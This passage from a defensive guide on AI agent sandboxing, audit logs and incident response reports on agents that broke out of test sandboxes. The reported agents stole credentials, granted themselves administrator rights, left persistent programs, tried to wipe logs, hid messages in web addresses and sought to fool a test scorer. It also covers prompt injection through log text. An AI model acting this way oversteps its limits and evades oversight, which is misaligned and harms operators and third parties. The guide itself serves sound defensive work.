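| Revoke credentials | The on-call responder for a run's own keys, and a named system owner for shared ones | For a run's own keys, the loss of its network access |
| Notify those affected | A named security lead, who consults lawyers but does not need their approval | None, but a deadline of 24 hours applies |
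| Reconstruct | An investigator from outside the agent's team | None |

The operator can undo all the automatic steps by resuming the frozen run and issuing a new key. These steps also lose little agent time if the alert rule raises few false alarms. The stricter rule in the last section's example raised about 10 false alarms in 10,000 runs, so freezing each of those runs for half an hour would lose about 5 hours of agent time. The looser rule raised about 200 false alarms and would lose about 100 hours, which may be acceptable for hacking tests but probably not for package updates.

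The responder should be able to stop a run without the owning team's consent, because that team loses its results when the run stops. Someone senior can review the decision afterwards, but nobody should blame the responder for a false alarm, or the next responder will hesitate.

OpenAI has since adopted similar rules. Its monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing as well as internal coding, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep the test running.

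OpenAI is also building tools that halt every test of a given type at once, and others that end a test if the person paged does not respond. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys, and automatic probes that check whether the controls still work. Its revised response plan will specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Even with the two half-hour limits, an hour could pass before anyone stops a run. That would have been soon enough on 19 July, when the agents took 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert to read the stored secrets, but too slow on 11 July. That day, Hugging Face's server first disclosed its internal settings at 04:38, and its credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The supervisor should therefore cut network access at once and leave the slower decisions to a person.

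### Preserving evidence and stopping the agents

Preserving the record should take seconds, because the supervisor's entries are already on another machine. The operator suspends all scheduled deletion, sends the latest hash and entry count to the witness, and freezes the sandbox with its memory and disk intact. Freezing the sandbox is more complicated than deleting it, but it preserves the programs the agent wrote and anything the agent had not yet sent.

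Automatic clean-up has to stop too. Many of METR's transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset to an earlier state. Some agents tried, apparently without success, to trigger such a reset to wipe recent entries.

Shared services need the same treatment. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages before they were copied, but could not rule it out. The theft of the sensor credentials is another reason to keep the keys to the audit trail's account out of the company's general store of secrets.

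The operator should cut the network at the supervisor and at every internal service the agent can use. In OpenShell, the operator should also leave the supervisor process running, or nobody will be able to resume the frozen run.

Programs that an agent started can keep running after the operator ends the agent's loop. Some of OpenAI's agents set up "trip-wires", small programs that sent information to the message board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Others left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked every five seconds for new commands. The operator can freeze the trip-wires along with the sandbox, but only Hugging Face can remove the program on its machines.

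A run is related if it shares a service, a credential, a model or a set of tasks with the one that raised the alarm. Finding all related runs can take days. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July and reported that all runs of the internal model family were shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still in use. An operator can shorten this search by recording each run's model version and task set next to its identifier in the supervisor's log.

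The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, contained an incident in its own cyber testing within about an hour. OpenAI's test had launched tens of thousands of agents, which may explain part of the difference. But the number of agents cannot explain the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI's responders had already found the right test by then.

Restarting the runs needs as much care as stopping them. Within 12 hours of coming online on 6 July, the rebuilt package service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. Before a restart, someone other than the person who made the repair should read every request rejected since the repair and confirm that the original route is closed. If the rejected requests show that agents are still looking for a way out, the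 runs should stay stopped until someone finds out what else those agents can reach.

### Revoking credentials and notifying others

The operator should revoke every credential the agent could have read, because the log may not show which ones it copied. On 19 July that would have meant all 956 secrets. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials with few rights. The short lifetime leaves fewer credentials to revoke, because many will have expired before the operator gets to them.

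The operator should first revoke any keys that can create other credentials. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy that the first group had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. Revoking individual tokens would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could make new ones. The operator also has to look for accounts that an agent created while it had access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July.

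The operator should notify another organisation as soon as it finds that organisation's credentials or private data in a run, even if nobody knows yet whether the agent got in, because the organisation may have the missing evidence. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it turned out that the host name of OpenAI's package service and the account in which the agents had stored files both appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. A useful notice includes host names, addresses, account names and times in UTC, so that the recipient can search its logs.

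In an Australian case, notice of access to a portal on 18 June came on 10 September, 84 days later. An organisation that keeps its network logs for 60 days would by then have lost the entries it needed, and any stolen credential could have been in use for twelve weeks. Hugging Face, by comparison, published its first account three days after the attack ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users to replace their access tokens before it knew whose agents were responsible. It also informed law enforcement.

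An operator should set its own deadline for the first notice, because the law may not set one. The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only for internal research. The 24 hours in the table start at the first sign that an outsider is affected. The first notice can be short and state what is still unknown.

### Reconstructing the attack

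Hugging Face had to work out how it had been attacked. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had run much of the attack from a machine that another company's customer had left exposed. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with its own server records.

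The replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) covers 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, nearly three a minute. Investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and decoded most of the material the agents had encrypted. This let them trace the attack from the first malicious dataset to the company's source code, list the credentials the agents had touched, and establish that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content.

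They could not recover the rest of the outside machine's logs or decode some of the material, and they could not see inside OpenAI's sandboxes. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was responsible. Even in its later reconstruction, it could only infer that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

An outside security team found another fragment in two public repositories where the agents had stored files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the team retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed there. The uploads span less than nine hours, but those hours include the period when the agents were rapidly gaining access.

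METR and Redwood Research used the message board and the transcripts to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. Because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, they reached a different conclusion about the motive. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and many were already confident that their own task was impossible.

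The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the timestamps and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. A supervisor that timestamps every entry would have saved them this work, at least for network activity.

To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of what agents had done there. Any investigator with two independent records should make the same check before drawing conclusions from what is missing in either one.

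Both investigations needed AI models to get through the material, and safety filters hindered both. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR's team had similar trouble until OpenAI switched off the filters for them. An operator should therefore choose a model for this work in advance and test it on old attack logs.

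People also need to check the analysis. METR spent about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, and its AI analysts made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and access training data to conduct a thorough inquiry. In this case, METR had most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and its inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An operator that wants outsiders to be able to check its account should keep an encrypted copy of the exact model version with the logs, and agree on the terms of access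 before an incident occurs.

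## How to test that the arrangement holds

Operators can be wrong about whether a sandbox is sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. The machines were actually online because Anthropic and the partner running the tests had misunderstood each other. In six runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date to April, but nobody noticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Anthropic concludes that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A single attempt to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox might have revealed that it was not sealed.

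### Five acceptance tests

Before the first real run, the operator should perform five tests in a disposable sandbox with production settings but no real credentials. The tester needs a canary, an outside server that the operator controls and that logs everything it receives, including name lookups.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Removes the proxy settings inside the sandbox, then tries to reach the canary by name and by numeric address, a private test server, and the bare metadata address | Nothing arrives at either server, not even a name lookup, the metadata address does not answer, and a permitted request through the proxy succeeds |
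| Log access | Uses the agent's account to try to write to the log, delete it, rotate it (close the file and start a new one) and stop the supervisor | Every attempt fails, the old entries still match the witness's hash, and the log survives the sandbox's deletion |
| Outage | Stops the proxy, and separately fills the log storage, while the sandbox keeps sending permitted requests to the canary | Nothing reaches the canary after the failure, someone receives an alert, and the log shows when the outage began and ended |
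| Planted requests | Sends a prepared list of forbidden requests | The supervisor refuses every one and logs each with the correct run, destination and reason |
| Policy change | Changes a rule by every available method, such as approving a blocked host or editing the policy file | Each change either fails or leaves an entry with the person, the time, and the old and new policy hashes |

A connection can fail because name lookups are broken or a certificate is missing, and a tester could mistake that for a working block. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* therefore recommends confirming that an approved route works in the same sandbox. Aident sells a service that makes API calls for agents, but this advice does not depend on its product. The tester should also open a direct route in a spare copy of the sandbox and confirm that the test for direct connections detects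 it.

The outage test checks that the system fails closed, meaning it refuses requests when the proxy or the log stops working. The tester should open a connection before filling the log's storage, because a proxy that checks the log only when a connection opens may keep relaying requests through one that is already open. Failing closed also lets an agent halt work by flooding the log, so each run needs its own storage limit to keep it from stopping the others.

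The direct-route test has to start from both the sandbox and the internal services it can reach, because OpenAI's agents got out through a package service. OpenAI now plans to test supporting services and configuration along with the individual controls. It is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. A tester can check these controls by trying to add a network route with administrator rights inside the sandbox.

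The direct-route test and a few planted requests take less than a minute, so the operator can repeat them after every configuration change and at the start of each run. The log-access test is necessary after a change to accounts, shared folders or storage, the outage test after a change to the proxy or logging software, and the policy-change test after a change to the tools that edit the policy. Operators can easily misjudge what a change affects, so the safest approach is a script that runs all five tests in a spare copy of the setup and blocks deployment until they pass. Aident AI advises saving the command, time, policy version, expected and actual results, and log reference for each test.

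### Comparing the audit trail with other records

The acceptance tests cover only traffic the tester creates. To find out whether the log misses real traffic, the operator has to compare it with a record from another system, such as the edge firewall's connection log or the receiving service's request log.

Suppose that on one day the audit trail lists 4,812 outgoing connections and the firewall lists 4,815 from the supervisor's machine. The totals suggest that three entries are missing. Matching the connections individually by time, address and port gives a different result (the figures are invented):

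| Where the connection appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both records | 4,809 |
| Firewall log only | 6 |
| Audit trail only | 3 |

Four of the six connections are the supervisor machine's own software updates. The other two are unexplained, and either could be an agent's connection that the supervisor failed to log. The three that appear only in the audit trail may have failed before they reached the firewall.

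Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

Coverage is M/N, where N is the number of events that should have a log entry and M is the number that do. Here N is 4,811, after subtracting the four software updates, and M is 4,809, so coverage is 99.96%. N must come from a source other than the log being tested, because otherwise an unlogged connection would be missing from both numbers. Even 100% coverage does not prove that the log is complete, since the firewall may have missed the same connection as the log.

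Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this kind of matching on the records that agent harnesses write. They kept a separate log of the traffic between harness and model, and of the processes and file changes in the sandbox. They then altered one item in copies of the harness's records and compared the records with the log in both directions. On one set of runs, with every rule fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found real gaps in 15 of the unaltered records. One harness, SWE-agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

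People and models that only read the records did much worse. On another set of 115 altered records, the most accurate model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, detected 37%. So an operator should leave the matching to a script and have people investigate the mismatches.

The script needs a list of exceptions, such as the software updates, and the operator should finalize that list before the test. On a third set of records, Dai and colleagues wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when they used the exceptions they had named in advance, and 1 after they added more. But they had read the records before writing some of the additions, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how the script would perform on new data.

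A record held by another company is especially useful because the operator cannot rewrite it. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs matched the researchers' log byte for byte.

A firewall beyond the proxy cannot count the requests that the proxy refused, because they never leave the machine. Those refusals may change the meaning of a later action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log includes the email but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, and that the agent then changed the content and got a person's approval. Planting forbidden requests is the most direct way to measure how often such refusals go unrecorded.

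### What 300 planted requests establish

Suppose a tester plants 300 forbidden requests and finds all of them in the log. If the supervisor fails to log a share q of such requests, the chance of no misses in n independent attempts is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 requests finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one miss.

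| Planted requests, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows in 20,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

If one of the 300 is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The tester should find and repair the fault, then restart the count.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Software usually treats identical requests identically, so running one curl command 300 times in a loop is closer to one test than to 300. The tester should vary the sandbox, the calling program, the destination and the time, and should send some requests in bursts, when a logging program is most likely to drop entries.

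The result also applies only to the kind of request planted. If all 300 were encrypted web requests to unlisted hosts, the test provides almost no evidence about name lookups or about requests that use a forbidden method on a permitted host. A 1% bound for each of five kinds requires 300 requests per kind, or 1,500 in total, which takes 25 minutes at one per second.

When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a log test that finds no faults, because a script that searches only for the host name would accept an entry that names the wrong run.

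Planting requests at random finds ordinary faults, but an agent trying to evade the log will try requests that nobody thought to plant. The operator should therefore also give a capable model the rules and ask it to defeat them. Dai and colleagues asked a model to add false messages that their comparison would accept. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. They changed one line of code so that each genuine sentence could match only one entry, and the model failed in all 50 attempts in the next round. A network comparison should use the same fix, because one logged connection could otherwise account for two real ones.

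### The claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as one of six examples of claims that operators commonly make. It argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the package-update sandboxes, the operator could rewrite the claim like this:

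| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Logging policy, version 4: every outgoing connection must have an entry, and nobody may alter or remove one |
| Scope | All package-update runs in September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Audit trail (the supervisor), connection log (a firewall run by the network team), hashes and entry counts (an outside witness) |
| Supported if | Every sandbox connection in a complete firewall log matches an entry, and the audit trail matches every stored hash and count |
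| Contradicted if | The firewall log proves that a sandbox made a connection with no entry, or the audit trail fails to match a stored hash |
| Undecidable if | A necessary record is missing or does not identify the sender |

The rewritten claim omits "tamper-proof" because this kind of evidence cannot support that term. The hashes can show that nobody changed the entries after the witness received them, but not that changing them was impossible. Events without a second record also remain unproved.

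The paper proves this last point by comparing two hypothetical versions of September with identical records. In one, the agent kept to the policy throughout. In the other, it also took a forbidden action that it left out of its log and that no independent record covers. Because the records are the same, an auditor must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

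Even with an independent record, support may require a gateway that no action can bypass, according to the paper. The direct-route test therefore matters even to an auditor who cares only about the log.

"Undecidable" will probably be a common verdict. In one of the paper's invented cases, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent a separate account would rule out the last explanation. If a storage fault destroyed the log needed for a verdict, the auditor should report the loss as a separate failure rather than assume a violation.

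The paper does not test its method on real claims, but the method gives buyers two good questions to ask a vendor: which record does the agent not write, and can the buyer or the buyer's auditor obtain it?

### Separating the people in charge

An operator who cannot edit the log unnoticed can still leave it intact and permit every host for ten minutes. Businesses limit a similar risk by having one person approve a payment and another make it. The same division works for agents:

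| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent team | Start and stop runs, propose policy changes | Approve its own proposals, write to the log |
| Policy owner | Approve and install policy changes | Run agents, delete log entries |
| Log holder | Store and release entries, delete them when the retention period ends | Run agents, change the policy |

The rule should apply only to changes that loosen the policy, so that an on-call responder can still cut off access at once.

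The tester should repeat the log-access and policy-change tests from each role's account. The log holder should keep the list of planted requests, so that the people who maintain the supervisor cannot prepare for them. The log holder should also compare the policy hashes in the log with the approved versions. If an agent made any requests during the ten minutes of open access, the log entries for those requests will contain a hash that nobody approved.

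Brömme recommends a similar separation and suggests that small teams approximate it with separate keys, outside audit services or read-only observers. In a team of two, one person can run the agents while the other approves policy changes. They can send the log to outside storage with a retention period that neither can shorten, and a developer working alone can use such storage too. Someone could still loosen the policy, but could not remove the evidence before the retention period ends.

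### Treating log text as untrusted input

Even in a log that only the supervisor can write to, some text, such as host names and paths, comes from the agent. OpenAI found that agents in training had encoded messages to each other in web addresses on a shared page. A path in an audit trail could likewise contain a message for whoever reads it.

Control characters in a log entry can hide a line from a person reading the log in a terminal, and a web dashboard may run code that an entry contains. The log viewer should display agent text as plain text, make control characters visible and disable links. The person reading the log should use an account with no rights over production systems.

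Ordinary sentences in a log can mislead a model that reviews it. For example, a path might state that the run has already passed review. Brömme warns that an auditing agent's inputs can manipulate it, so its findings need checking. Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false result entered their log of model traffic and misled a model reviewing that log. Their separate log of process results revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

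Ordinary code should therefore compute the important facts, such as counts, decisions and bytes sent, and give them to the reviewing model separately from the agent's text. The prompt should label that text as quoted data. Labels will not stop every planted instruction, so the model should have no tools, no network access and no authority to close an alert. It should cite entry numbers for each finding, and a script should check those numbers. In *Hearsay*, between 4% and 15% of the passages that the three models quoted as evidence were not in the material.

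The operator can also test the reviewing model with planted requests. A few can contain a harmless instruction in the path, such as to include a certain word in the summary, and the model fails the test if it obeys.

A second model adds less assurance if it resembles the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that two agents on the same underlying system amount to one opinion. In its mathematical model, an internal audit that uses the audited agent's model family and the provider's own logs finds nothing in the worst case. This result is derived from assumptions, not measured, but it is a good reason to use a different model for the review and give it a record that the agent's side did not write.

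### Outside verification, privacy and cost

An outside auditor can detect problems that everyone inside has a reason to hide, but the records the auditor needs may contain customer data or secrets. After its three incidents, Anthropic discussed a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts. It planned to publish only one, lightly redacted, because the others could have exposed the affected organisations.

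*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer. It recommends making records tamper-evident only if a conclusion depends on them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule requires. To check the completeness of a network log, an auditor needs times, run identifiers, destinations and ports, but not paths or file contents. The auditor could then choose 100 entries at random and read only those in full.

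Staff time costs more than storage. In the example above, examining nine mismatches a day at 15 minutes each would take more than two hours, until the exception list covered the routine ones. The separate log in *Hearsay* had to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although the way the researchers stored it raised this to 2.78 times. A firewall's connection log is far smaller.

When agents update public packages in a sandbox without credentials, a monthly comparison by a colleague from another team is probably enough. An outside auditor is worth the expense if customers rely on the log or if the agents have strong hacking skills. The contract should state which fields the auditor will receive, how long the auditor may keep them, and who may read the entries chosen for full inspection.
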